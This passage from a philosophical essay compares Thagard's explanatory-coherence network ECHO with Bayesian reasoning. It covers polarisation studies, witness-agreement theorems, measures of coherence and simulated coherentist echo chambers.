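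4. Merge competing hypotheses in the same way, but make the evidence less probable when both are true.
5. Attach a dummy variable to each observation, so that the observation starts out probable but can still turn out to be false. Treat an analogy as a reason to raise a hypothesis's starting probability.

The merging soon becomes impractical. In the Copernicus simulation, chains of cooperation and competition connect all 80 hypotheses that explain something. A single variable for all of them would have 2^80 values, or about 10^24. Thagard concludes that ECHO has a probabilistic interpretation, but that only "Eternal Beings" could use it.

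The fourth step makes the Bayesian network look worse than it is. In an example of Pearl's, Holmes learns that his burglar alarm has sounded and then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set it off. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1% chance of happening on any day, independently, and that either always sets off the alarm and nothing else does. In 10,000 days, the alarm would sound on about 199, and about 100 of those would have a burglary. The alarm therefore raises the probability of a burglary to about 50%, and the news of the earthquake lowers it back to 1%.

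Bayesians call this explaining away. The two hypotheses compete even though the alarm is no less likely to sound when both are true. Thagard mentions the effect in a note but says that hypotheses competing to explain several pieces of evidence usually need to be merged, because they create loops. Loops make the calculation harder but do not prevent explaining away. The rule in step 4 is also false for many real causes. For example, a patient with both asthma and an infection is more likely to cough than a patient with only one.

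### The Bayesian reply

The weights in Thagard's ECHO model are at least as arbitrary as the starting probabilities that critics of Bayesian reasoning often complain about. Thagard chose his standard settings because networks that used them tended to settle quickly, a reason unrelated to how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. A starting probability, by contrast, can come from a count, such as the number of mornings on which someone has seen a wolf.

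The meaning of an activation is also unclear. Thagard suggests converting activations to probabilities by adding 1, dividing by 2, and rescaling the results for rival hypotheses so that they add up to 1. In the original wolf network, this turns .51 for the wolf and −.17 for the husky into 65% and 35%. The Bayesian calculation with the same two observations gave the wolf 69%, but the agreement is accidental. If wolves visited the park on one morning in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the Bayesian probability would fall to about 2%. ECHO's figure would stay at 65% because its input contains no frequencies.

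A programmer can add base rates to ECHO. Thagard represents a burglary rate as a hypothesis that explains both the crime statistics and the particular burglary, with a strength that matches the rate. But he accepts that ECHO may give the wrong answer when all the probabilities are known, and he would use probability theory then. On the meaning of activations, he replies only that philosophers also disagree about what probabilities mean. They do, but an activation of .51 can't be checked the way a forecaster's probabilities can, by seeing whether it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance.

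The most serious objection to ECHO is that it counts evidence twice. Suppose a network contains only Anna's report and the wolf hypothesis, with the usual settings. If activation could pass only from the report to the hypothesis, the report would settle at .44 and the hypothesis at .26. With ECHO's two-way link, they settle at .51 and .29. The report has gained support from a hypothesis whose only support is the report. Pearl's method prevents this by excluding from each message anything that came from its recipient. In a network with loops, the same support can still return by another route, which is one reason to merge variables.

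Influence can legitimately run in both directions. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a report changes the probability of the claim and the claim changes the credibility of the source. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that even a network with two-way links can obey the laws of probability. Their example is the Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random, with chances that depend on their neighbours. Over a long run, the share of time the machine spends in each pattern is that pattern's probability, and the most coherent patterns are the most probable. A coherence theorist could therefore avoid double counting, but only if the weights had a probabilistic meaning, which ECHO's weights lack.

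Simon and Read also consider the approaches compatible. They argue that the brain can only approximate Bayesian reasoning, and that a coherence network describes the hardware that performs the approximation. They add that no Bayesian account they know of covers as many biases as theirs. Breadth is an advantage, but a theory will fit many results if researchers can choose its links freely. Legal scholars have the same dispute. In *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*, Mackor is agnostic about whether coherence reduces to probability, and denies that the joint study shows the probabilistic approach is superior.

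### How a Bayesian can seem biased

In an experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies and reported moving further apart. Jern and colleagues show that such polarisation can be rational, although many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational.

If a hypothesis alone determines how likely the evidence is, and two people agree on those likelihoods, both must revise their belief in the hypothesis in the same direction. They can revise it in opposite directions when something else also affects the evidence. Suppose two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. If one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

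In Jern and colleagues' version of the death penalty experiment, the extra factor is expert opinion. If most experts are right about deterrence, a study has a 90% chance of reaching the right result. If most experts are wrong, their bias interferes and a study is equally likely to go either way. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. She reads one study that finds deterrence and then one that does not:

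| Does it deter murder? | Do most experts think so? | Alice's starting probability | Chance of these two results | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | .64 | .5 × .5 = .25 | .160 |
| Yes | Yes | .16 | .9 × .1 = .09 | .014 |
| No | No | .16 | .1 × .9 = .09 | .014 |
| No | Yes | .04 | .5 × .5 = .25 | .010 |

The first two products make up 88% of the total, so Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. Conflicting results suggest that the experts are wrong, which Alice already thought because they denied deterrence. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, and the same two studies lower his belief in deterrence from 20% to 12%.

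In this model, Alice still responds to contrary evidence. If she reads only the study that finds no deterrence, her belief falls from 80% to 67%. This matches Guess and Coppock's finding that people move towards reports that contradict their views. Polarisation can also arise without carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues chose the probabilities at random, between 5% and 12% of the networks that could produce polarisation did so.

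But nobody asked the Stanford students what they thought the experts believed. Jern and colleagues claim only that their explanation is possible, which means the 1979 results don't prove that the students were irrational. They then ran an experiment in which they could control people's assumptions. A chart showed 417 participants how common four diseases were among people with a patient's symptoms. The diseases belonged to two classes, one more common than the other. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, saw two conflicting test results, and judged again.

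In one condition, the tests pointed to a very common disease in the more likely class and a rare one in the other. A Bayesian should treat the rare result as a probable error and become more confident in the more likely class. In another condition, the pattern was reversed, and a Bayesian should become less confident in that class. In the control condition, each test identified only a class, so the two results cancelled out.

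When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of participants became more sure in the first condition, compared with 22% of the control group. In the second condition, 63% became less sure, compared with 39% of the control group. Without that question, the most common response in the first condition was to become less sure. People's starting beliefs therefore affected their response in the way Bayes' rule requires, but many participants did not follow the rule.

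### Distrust of climate scientists

John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky fitted a similar network to real opinions in *Rational Irrationality* (2016). They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians, some of whom first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Among Australians, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming most for strong supporters of free markets, whereas the strongest American supporters of free markets accepted it less if they had read the message. This difference between the countries was not quite statistically significant for acceptance, but it was for the share of climate trends that people attributed to human activity.

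In the fitted network, support for free markets affects both acceptance of human-caused warming and trust in climate scientists, and these two beliefs determine how likely a scientific consensus seems. Learning of the consensus lowers acceptance from 18% to 8% for an imaginary American with the strongest possible support for free markets, but raises it from 5% to 16% for an imaginary Australian with the same support.

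Cook and Lewandowsky emphasise the estimate that Americans who reject human-caused warming and distrust the scientists expect a consensus anyway, with a probability of .84, perhaps because they think scientists would fabricate one. The Australian figure is .48. But this difference does not explain why the imaginary American's acceptance falls, because it still falls, to 13%, with .48 in the American network.

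The probability of a consensus if warming is real but the scientists are untrustworthy matters more. It is only .04 in the American network, compared with .94 in the Australian network. Putting .94 into the American network makes acceptance rise to 24%. Few people accept human-caused warming while distrusting climate scientists, so the survey provides little information about this number. Cook and Lewandowsky had expected it to be unimportant. Their study shows that a Bayesian network can reproduce the pattern, but it is weak evidence about why the Americans responded as they did. They also leave open whether it is rational to expect a fabricated consensus.

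### Sources who share their mistakes

In a preregistered experiment, Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024, *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*) directly changed people's beliefs about whether sources were independent. Three people who agree provide much better evidence if they reached their views independently. If each newspaper has a 20% chance of being wrong about a story, three people who read the same newspaper have a 20% chance of all being wrong. If they read different newspapers whose errors are independent, the chance is .2 × .2 × .2, or 0.8%.

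The 351 British participants read about politicians accused of things such as tax evasion. Three commentators said the politician was guilty and three said he was innocent. The members of one group of three had similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, while the members of the other differed from one another in all these ways. On a 100-point scale, the varied groups moved participants 9.3 points towards their view and the similar groups moved them 3.9 points. As a result, the same six opinions moved participants 8.0 points towards innocence when the similar group accused the politician, but 2.9 points towards guilt when the similar group defended him.

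This is good evidence that beliefs about independence can make people's views diverge. It does not show that they do so in politics, because the researchers told participants how similar the commentators were. Real partisans would have to notice the similarity themselves and disagree about whose side thinks more independently. The experiment also does not favour probability over coherence, because ECHO's principles of breadth and simplicity predict an effect in the same direction. One mistake in a shared newspaper would explain three false reports, while three separate newspapers would require three mistakes.

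Young and colleagues suggest that such background beliefs could explain why the polarisation Lord and colleagues found rarely replicates, since it would appear only when participants happened to hold the beliefs that produce it. This is plausible, but it protects the Bayesian account from refutation until someone measures those beliefs before showing people the evidence.

### Predicting your own change of mind

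Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that these models still miss something important. A standard Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. Before Alice reads two studies, she sees a 40% chance that they will conflict, a 30% chance that both will find deterrence, and a 30% chance that neither will. Her belief would then be 88%, 96% or 54% respectively, and the weighted average is the 80% she started with. If she knew that the studies would conflict, she should move to 88% before opening them.

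People can often predict which way their beliefs will shift. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* gives the examples of exposure to mixed evidence and discussion with like-minded people. Someone who moves to a very conservative town may likewise expect to become more conservative. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, no choice of background beliefs can make such a predictable shift rational. Dorst concludes that the assumptions are too strict, not that the people are irrational. Coherence-based reasoning does not rule out predictable shifts, since a network can drift towards whichever side is already ahead.

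### Three norms of reasoning

Simon and Read judge bias by three informal norms:

- **Justified backing:** only relevant considerations should affect a conclusion, and each should have its proper weight.
- **Invariance:** a judgement about one feature of a case should not change unless something logically relevant to it does.
- **Directionality:** reasoning should run from the evidence to the conclusion, and never back.

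They accept that the norms depend on the task. For example, it is reasonable to guess that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman, but not if both come from groups with the same average height.

A Bayesian can accept the idea of justified backing almost unchanged. Sympathy for a student whose brother has died is not evidence about whether she cheated, and wanting a claim to be true does not make it more probable. Belief in a conclusion is also irrelevant when people are asked only whether it follows from its premises. But when they judge whether a claim is true, their prior knowledge is part of the backing, and they would reason worse if they ignored it.

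Invariance is harder to apply, because evidence can be indirectly relevant. In the Jason Wells case, a confident eyewitness made people more willing to believe that Wells could have driven from the crime to a swimming event in about 40 minutes. Probability can require this kind of coherence shift. Suppose a juror is certain Wells was at the event and thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone could have made the drive in time. If Wells is guilty, he must have made it. A juror who is 40% sure of his guilt, taking all the evidence into account, should therefore put the probability that the drive was possible at .40 × 1 + .60 × .30, or 58%. If the eyewitness makes her 60% sure, this should rise to 72%.

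A Bayesian has to reject the norm of directionality as it stands. If a study reports that a herb cures cancer, a reader should suspect a flaw even if she has not found one. Lord and colleagues agreed that people may reasonably think less of a study with an unlikely result. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty should therefore disagree about which study is sound, by the same reasoning as in Bovens and Hartmann's model of sources. This justification for judging a study by its result weakens as readers learn more about the methods, and it fails when two arguments contain the same evidence, as in Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment.

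Lord and colleagues objected to the next step, in which people use the evidence they have just discounted or promoted to strengthen the belief that made them do so. Jern and colleagues reply that even this can be legitimate. In one of their examples, a doctor thinks there is a 65% chance that a disease belongs to a certain class. One test points to a common disease in that class, and another to a rare disease outside it. Each test identifies the right disease 70% of the time. The doctor should doubt the second result because the disease is rare, and her confidence that the disease belongs to the class should rise to 82%. If she ignores that result, her confidence rises to 90%, which is too high. A better norm than directionality would allow a conclusion to affect how people judge the evidence, but forbid counting anything twice.

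### Which results separate the theories?

Holyoak and Simon thought that a Bayesian would have difficulty explaining influence between logically unrelated issues. In the Quest case, Smith's bad record made students somewhat more inclined to think that the Internet resembles a newspaper. Jern and colleagues answer that dishonest people tend to say false things, so a bad record casts doubt on everything Smith argues, including his comparison with the telephone. The Quest data are too weak to show whether Smith's dishonesty or coherence explains the effect. In a better test, a neutral person would present the arguments, so that Smith's honesty had no bearing on them.

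Studies that assign people a conclusion provide stronger evidence. An assigned verdict is not evidence about the facts, so a Bayesian who understands this should ignore it. Yet Simon, Snow and Read's participants let such a verdict change how they evaluated the evidence, and the Bonn interns did the same after taking a side. Preparing a case might have given the interns new reasons, but a careful Bayesian would allow for the fact that the search covered only one side. Coherence-based reasoning predicts both results, and in these studies the shifts do look like errors.

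The order of evidence could also distinguish the theories. If two people receive the same independent evidence in different orders, Bayes' rule gives them the same final belief. Jern and colleagues accept that their account cannot explain coherence shifts that depend on order, though approximate Bayesian methods might. Simon and Read expect early information to have more effect, because the network has already moved towards a conclusion when later information arrives. Ordinary ECHO does not predict this, since it processes everything at once. Order effects would therefore support a network that settles while evidence is still arriving.

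Some patterns of belief change would be irrational under any starting beliefs. Jern and colleagues imagine a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin produces red, black or green. Simon and Read's published simulation of a death penalty supporter behaves this way, but Guess and Coppock's participants did not. The participants' results fit both Bayesian updating and ECHO with data priority.

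### What a decisive experiment would measure

A decisive experiment would first ask each participant how probable the conclusion is, and how probable each piece of evidence would be if the conclusion were true and if it were false. It would also ask how reliable and independent the sources are. Without these answers, a Bayesian can always suggest a background belief that would make the result rational. In their study of the bribery accusation, Sanna and colleagues asked some of these questions and used the answers to build a Bayesian network for each participant.

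The researchers would then push participants towards a conclusion without giving them any information about it, for example by flipping a coin in front of them to decide which side they will argue for. Participants would rate all the evidence again, including a point unrelated to either side's honesty or the truth of the conclusion. A Bayesian's ratings should not depend on the coin flip. If people's ratings moved towards the assigned side even on the unrelated point, coherence would explain the result but Bayes' rule would not.

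Participants should also predict their later opinions, which would test Dorst's claim that people can foresee which way their opinions will shift. Varying the order of the evidence would show whether early items have more influence. Simon and Read suggest tracking people's mouse movements as they choose between two answers, to see when they begin to favour one. Response times could test another of Thagard's predictions. If people reason with networks like Pearl's, adding hypotheses that cooperate or compete should slow them down sharply, whereas ECHO needs few extra steps.

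The final stage would test for double counting. After participants had re-rated the evidence, the researchers would ask them again for the probability of the conclusion, without telling them anything new. A Bayesian has already used all the evidence and should give the same answer. Someone who treats the improved ratings as new evidence will become more confident each time she reviews the case.

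## Does judging by coherence lead to truth?

Someone who counts her own re-rated evidence as new evidence is letting a belief support itself. Critics have long made a similar charge against coherence theories in general. They argue that if beliefs support only one another, none has any real support, and even a perfectly coherent system may have no connection to the world.

### Can beliefs support one another?

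Suppose a man believes A because of B, B because of C, and C because of A. If we doubt A, he can't remove the doubt by citing C, because C depends on A. Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that reasoning by coherence is not circular, because it doesn't proceed in steps. ECHO updates all its units together, so no proposition has to be justified before another.

Claims that depend on each other can still have a definite answer when they are evaluated together. Two equations can each contain both unknowns and have exactly one solution, as x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 do. But x = y and y = x also depend on each other, and they hold whenever x and y are the same number. Evaluating claims together is therefore not enough if nothing outside them fixes the answer.

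ECHO can have the same problem. Imagine a rumour that a secret club releases wolves in the park at night, that it has bribed the keepers, and that the keepers hide the tracks. The releases explain the bribe, the bribe explains why the keepers hide the tracks, and the hidden tracks explain how the releases can continue. None of the three claims explains anything anyone has observed. With ECHO's standard weights and starting activations of .01, all three settle at .375, so ECHO accepts the rumour. If they start at −.01, they settle at −.375 and ECHO rejects it. The claims support one another equally well in both cases, so the different outcomes depend only on the arbitrary starting value.

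A method of computing coherence therefore cannot by itself show that beliefs are justified. It explains how beliefs that depend on each other can reach a stable state, but beliefs based on an unfounded rumour can reach one too. To justify the result, a coherentist has to say what connects the network of beliefs to the world.

### Coherent fictions

The isolation objection is that a coherent system may be cut off from reality, like a well-plotted novel. A related objection is that many incompatible systems could be equally coherent, so coherence would justify all of them.

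Some philosophers, such as Brand Blanshard (1939), avoided the problem by holding that truth is coherence. Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that our most coherent account of the evidence counts against this view. In that account, the universe is more than 10 billion years old, while human representations have existed for less than a million years. A world therefore existed long before anyone represented it, and the aim of a belief should be to describe that world. He concedes that this doesn't refute the coherence theory of truth, but thinks it shows that the theory gives minds too large a role.

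If truth means fitting the world, a coherentist needs a reason to expect coherent beliefs to be true. Thagard and Verbeurgt base theirs on discriminating coherence, which favours observations without guaranteeing their acceptance. Observations and experiments come partly from causal contact with the world, so hypotheses that cohere with them are more than inventions of the mind. The rumour about the club lacks this contact. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that the problem is harder in ethics, where it isn't obvious what would serve as observation.

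This is a good answer to the isolation objection, but it depends on observations being fairly reliable as well as on coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classifies Thagard's theory as a form of weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some support but cannot create support from nothing. The classification seems right. Thagard objects to foundationalism because nobody has found a set of certain truths, whether of reason or of the senses, from which the rest of our knowledge follows. Weak foundationalism does not require certainty, so this objection does not apply to it.

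BonJour tried to give observation a role without this concession. He required a system of beliefs to contain laws that attribute high reliability to many beliefs that simply occur to a person, such as perceptual ones. The priority of observation would then come from inside the system. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, suspects that BonJour's theory depends entirely on this requirement. Thagard could similarly add "my eyesight is reliable" to the network as a hypothesis, but he would then have to remove the evidence unit, which gives observations their priority from outside.

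Data priority also doesn't protect people from false beliefs when they have seen too little evidence. Thagard says Osama bin Laden's theological and political beliefs were highly coherent for him and his followers. He suggests that everyday errors of this kind often come from ignoring some of the evidence or the alternatives. But in the history of science, even careful and well-informed people have accepted coherent theories that turned out to be false.

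### Theories that grow broader and deeper

Philosophers call the argument from these failures the pessimistic induction. In 1981, Larry Laudan listed successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, and the phlogiston theory. If so many past theories were false, we should expect ours to be false too. Thagard cannot reply that the old theories lacked coherence, because phlogiston was the best explanation of burning and rusting for most of the eighteenth century.

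The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought it was a sign of truth when a theory explained a kind of fact that its inventors had not had in mind, and he claimed that no such theory had ever proved false. His favourite examples were Newton's theory of gravitation and the wave theory of light, but physicists have since replaced both. The discarded phlogiston theory had also been extended, from burning to rusting and breathing. The same criticism applies to ECHO, which also favoured the wave theory.

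Thagard calls this kind of growth broadening, and adds a second requirement, deepening. A theory deepens when scientists discover why the mechanism it describes works, usually by finding out what its parts are made of and how those smaller parts behave. For example, according to the germ theory, viruses cause influenza. Biologists later discovered how these viruses attach to cells, enter them and reproduce, with independent evidence for each step. Nobody found a mechanism underlying phlogiston or the other theories on Laudan's list. Thagard concludes that a theory is probably at least approximately true if it is the most coherent one available and has both broadened and deepened.

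"Approximately" allows for corrections. When scientists deepened the atomic theory, they found that atoms, once defined as indivisible, have parts. But most of what the theory said about how atoms make up elements and compounds survived. Newton's theory failed to account for 43 arcseconds per century of the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, an error Thagard puts at only 8%.

He also explains why deepening should be a sign of truth. The world is organised in layers, from organisms to cells to molecules, and scientists study each layer with different instruments. A false theory is unlikely to be consistent with an independently tested account of the layer below.

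That explanation is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Thagard holds that survival alone is not enough reason to trust a recent theory, since a better one may not have had time to appear. Yet scientists discovered most of his deeper mechanisms only in the past century or so, so deepened theories have not had long to fail either. The humours are also an awkward case, because physicians in Galen's tradition explained them by the four elements (earth, air, fire and water), which they thought they had independent reasons to believe in. Thagard could reply that those reasons were bad, but physicians of the time could not have known that.

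Thagard's argument is also somewhat circular. He argues that approximate truth best explains why deepened theories survive, but this is itself an inference to the best explanation, the method whose reliability is in question. He accepts that the support is mutual. The argument helps people who already trust such inferences decide which ones to trust most, but it gives a sceptic no independent reason to trust any of them.

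Thagard's reply to radical scepticism has a similar weakness. He argues that the idea of machines feeding us a simulated world, as in the *Matrix* films, is shallow because no plausible technology could do it. He notes that even an animated film such as *Finding Nemo* takes years to make. But if our experiences were simulated, what we know about the limits of technology would be part of the simulation.

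Most everyday claims have no deep theory behind them, and Thagard says only that many of them may well be true anyway. For a report like Anna's, a better test of coherence is whether several people who agree are likely to be right.

### Two witnesses who agree

Thagard thinks probability cannot connect coherence to truth. We can count how often a card is a spade, but there is no comparable frequency for general relativity. People can have degrees of belief about relativity, but these may be far from the truth. The objection is weaker for witnesses, because we can check how often they are right.

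In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that fairly unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable by telling it independently, as long as each report has at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour replied in 1985 that no such credibility is necessary, because if enough witnesses agree, the only available explanation will be that they are telling the truth. Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that probability theory contradicts BonJour on the usual reading of his claim, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different facts. The proof has two assumptions:

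- **Independence:** once we know whether a claim is true, one witness's report tells us nothing more about what the other will say.
- **No individual credibility:** a single report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged.

If one report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness must be equally likely to make that report whether the claim is true or false. Suppose each of two independent witnesses has a 10% chance of naming a suspect called Forbes, whether or not he is guilty. The chance that both name him is then 1% in either case, so their agreement is not evidence either way.

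Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out a model of Olsson's that shows what a little credibility adds. Either all the witnesses were close to the crime and always name the culprit, or all were far away and name someone at random. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and a 10% chance that the witnesses were close. In 10,000 such cases, two witnesses would be reliable in 1,000, and would both name Forbes in the 100 of those in which he was guilty. In the other 9,000 cases, they would both name him by chance in 90, and he would be guilty in 9 of these. He would therefore be guilty in 109 of the 190 cases in which both named him, or 57%. The same method gives the other figures:

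| Chance that the witnesses are reliable | Probability of guilt after one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 11% | 18% | 55% |
| 10% | 19% | 57% | 93% |

The top row illustrates the theorem, and the middle row shows how little credibility Lewis needed. A single report hardly changes the probability that Forbes is guilty, but three that agree raise it above one half.

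Independence matters just as much, because witnesses who agreed on a story beforehand don't make it more probable. If they did, Lewis remarked, unreliable reporters would serve the truth by coordinating their stories.

The theorem also applies to a single person's beliefs if we treat each belief as a report that something is true. If her believing a claim made it no more likely to be true, and her beliefs were independent in the required sense, their coherence would not make them more likely to be true either.

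### Does the theorem refute coherentism?

Roche argues in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* that the theorem alone does not refute coherentism, because its assumption of no credibility is more pessimistic about witnesses than it sounds. Suppose each witness either always tells the truth or always lies, and a liar is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects. A single report leaves the probability of Forbes's guilt at 10% only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Someone who knows nothing about the witnesses would more naturally treat the two possibilities as equally likely. One report then raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second independent report raises it to 90%.

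Roche also suggests that BonJour may instead have meant that a report lacks credibility if, after that one report, the claim is no more likely to be true than false. On that reading, BonJour was right that agreement among such reports can make a claim likely to be true. In the bottom row of the table, Forbes is probably innocent given one report but almost certainly guilty given three.

Olsson objects that this gives each report some credibility before anyone considers coherence, which BonJour's theory was supposed to avoid. Roche replies that credibility in this statistical sense is not the same as justification. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. When Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, the president probably is there. A coherentist can accept this and still say that Norman's belief is unjustified, because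 none of his other beliefs support it.

This reply saves coherentism as a theory of justification, but it means that coherence leads to truth only if something else, such as working eyes or honest witnesses, already connects beliefs with facts.

### Is the more coherent story more probable?

Even if coherence can raise probability, a more coherent set of beliefs might not always be more probable than a less coherent one. In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out that people often make a set more coherent by adding an explanation, but every addition makes it less likely that the whole set is true. For example, the story that a wolf was in the park and a lorry carrying wolves had overturned can't be more probable than the story that a wolf was in the park.

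Luc Bovens and Olsson answered that the evidence for the addition matters too. With only Anna's report, the probability of a wolf was about 31%. Suppose a newspaper report then makes the lorry accident 99% certain, and there is an even chance of a wolf in the park after such an accident. Given both reports, the probability of a wolf and an accident together is about 98%. The longer story is now more probable than the shorter one was before the newspaper report.

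To compare the coherence of two stories, we need a way to measure it. Olsson and David Glass proposed measuring overlap, which is the probability that all the statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure instead divides the probability that all are true by what that probability would be if the statements were unrelated. If two witnesses both name Forbes, the overlap is 1 and Shogenji's measure is 10. If both say only that the culprit was one of three particular suspects, the overlap is still 1, but Shogenji's measure falls to 3.3 because the agreement is less striking.

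In 2003, Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of this kind can always give the more probable story the higher score, even if all the reports are independent, have some credibility and are equally reliable. A small example shows why. Two stories each consist of three statements, and each story has a 10% chance of being wholly true. In Story A, there is an 80% chance that all three statements are false and a 10% chance that exactly one is. In Story B, there is a 90% chance that exactly two are false. Story A is more coherent on both measures, with an overlap of .50 against .10. Now suppose an independent witness reports each statement:

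| How much likelier a witness is to report a true statement than a false one | Probability that Story A is wholly true | Probability that Story B is wholly true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40% | 31% |
| 20 times | 95% | 98% |

Story A, the more coherent one, is more probable when the witnesses are poor, but Story B is more probable when they are good. The main risk to Story A is a single false statement, which takes only one mistaken report. Story B is wrong only if two reports are mistaken, which seldom happens with good witnesses. A measure that depends only on the stories' content cannot take the witnesses' reliability into account.

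The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but coherence can still be a useful guide. In computer simulations from 2007 and 2008, Staffan Angere found that, for almost every established measure, the more coherent of two sets of reports was usually the more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some measures did better than others. Angere recommends coherence as a rule of thumb for choosing between sets of information when more reliable methods are unavailable.

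### Poston's two replies

These results all use probabilistic definitions of coherence. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, argues that Thagard's theory supports BonJour's intuition. He first models a single witness about whom we know nothing. The hypothesis that she is reliable and telling the truth explains her report, and so does the hypothesis that she is unreliable and her report is false. These hypotheses contradict each other and tie, so a single report favours neither.

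With two witnesses, the evidence is that each made the report, that the reports agree, and that nobody saw the witnesses in contact. Poston gives two joint explanations of the agreement: either both witnesses are truthful and independent, or both are misleading and have colluded. These explanations are otherwise equally good, but independence also explains why nobody saw any contact, which favours truth-telling.

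Poston gives every constraint the same weight and reports that the truthful division has the highest score, 12. His total leaves out three pairs of rejected hypotheses that also fit together. By Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition, the truthful division scores 15 and the collusion division 14, but accepting every proposition, including all the contradictory pairs, scores 17. Poston's result therefore holds only with either a rule against accepting contradictions or Thagard's usual weights, which give contradictions more weight and joint explanations less. With those weights, the truthful division scores .42, collusion .38, and accepting everything .36.

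A more basic problem is that a tie in ECHO differs from the theorem's assumption of no credibility. ECHO treats the truthful and misleading hypotheses as equally good after one report. If we read this as a 50% chance that the report is true, and the claim had a 10% chance beforehand, the report has raised the claim's probability from 10% to 50%. ECHO cannot represent this increase because it has no starting probability. Poston's single witness is therefore more like Roche's witness of unknown honesty than a witness whose report leaves the claim's probability unchanged.

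The network also has no hypothesis that two misleading witnesses agreed by chance, which is the main alternative to truth-telling when witnesses are independent. Poston does consider two witnesses, Tim and Tam, who each toss a coin to decide what to say. He leaves truth-telling out of their network because the set-up rules it out, so the network cannot be used to assess whether their claim is true. But to leave it out, the modeller must already know that the reports have no connection with the facts. Poston's model shows that agreement can favour truth-telling when truth-telling is possible. The Bayesian table shows the same thing for any chance of reliability above zero, so the model addresses a different question and does not avoid the theorem's conclusion.

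His other paper accepts probability theory but disputes what the theorem means. Poston recalls seeing an odd shadow in his son's bedroom one night. A day later his two-year-old said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter, who often pretended to see animals, said it too. None of these had seemed to him like evidence of a snake, but together they made him search the room, and he found one. He says the reports had no credibility for him until he noticed that they fitted together, and the coherence then changed how he saw each of them.

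A Bayesian can describe much of this without special rules. If Poston had thought there was even a tiny chance that his children meant what they said, three signs that were each too weak to notice could together have justified a search. Poston replies that people sometimes take an assumption for granted, giving it a probability of 1, which ordinary updating can never lower. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will still be certain after 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. She should reconsider, and Poston proposes that coherence can likewise prompt people to revise an assumption they had treated as certain.

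This is a realistic account of how people discover that they have been ignoring good evidence. It does not contradict the theorem, because it applies only after a person has stopped assuming that the reports are worthless. Poston also needs to say when coherence should prompt such a revision, because Tim and Tam agree with each other too, and it would be a mistake to start trusting them for that reason.

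### Communities that filter news by coherence

People who use coherence to decide which information to accept may never hear the reports that would correct them. Justin and Trpin simulated this risk in *Coherentist Echo Chambers*. They started from C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between an epistemic bubble, whose members do not hear some sources, and an echo chamber, whose members distrust them. New information can break up a bubble, but people in an echo chamber dismiss it. Nguyen thinks creating an echo chamber usually involves discrediting outsiders. Justin and Trpin asked whether an echo chamber could develop without anyone discrediting them.

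Their simulated world has four features: whether it is cloudy, whether a sprinkler is on, whether it is raining, and whether the grass is wet. Ten agents know which features affect which and try to learn the probabilities. In each of 300 rounds, every agent collects 100 observations and shares information with its neighbours. The agents begin with false beliefs, and at first all their observations come from a misleading source. The chance of drawing on that source falls by one percentage point per round, so after round 100 all their observations are accurate.

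Ordinary agents update their beliefs when they receive new information. The two, five or eight "coherentist" agents in each group first work out the most probable state of the world, such as "cloudy, sprinkler off, raining, grass wet", with and without the new information. If the information would make that state less coherent, they ignore it.

The ordinary agents reliably came close to the truth. On average, the coherentists kept inaccurate beliefs and hardly changed them after round 100, although they were then receiving only accurate information. The table shows how far their beliefs were from the truth at the end, where 0 would be a perfect match. Each range covers the averages for groups with two, five and eight coherentists. In the wheel, agents form a ring around one member who is connected to everyone:

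| Measure of coherence | All connected | Wheel | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | .52–.54 | .56–.59 | .65–.71 |
| Shogenji's measure | .35–.48 | .41–.46 | .42–.48 |
| A combination of the two | .52–.63 | .56–.63 | .63–.67 |

More communication usually helped, but it did not free the coherentists. The number of coherentists in a group made no consistent difference.

The trap probably depends on the misleading source being more coherent than the truth, a condition Justin and Trpin built into every run. They defend this by noting that conspiracy theories often explain events more neatly than the evidence does. If the truth were more coherent, accurate information should pass the agents' test, and the same test might protect them from later falsehoods. They call this an important check for future work. They also stress that such an idealised model shows only how echo chambers could form,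 not how real ones do.

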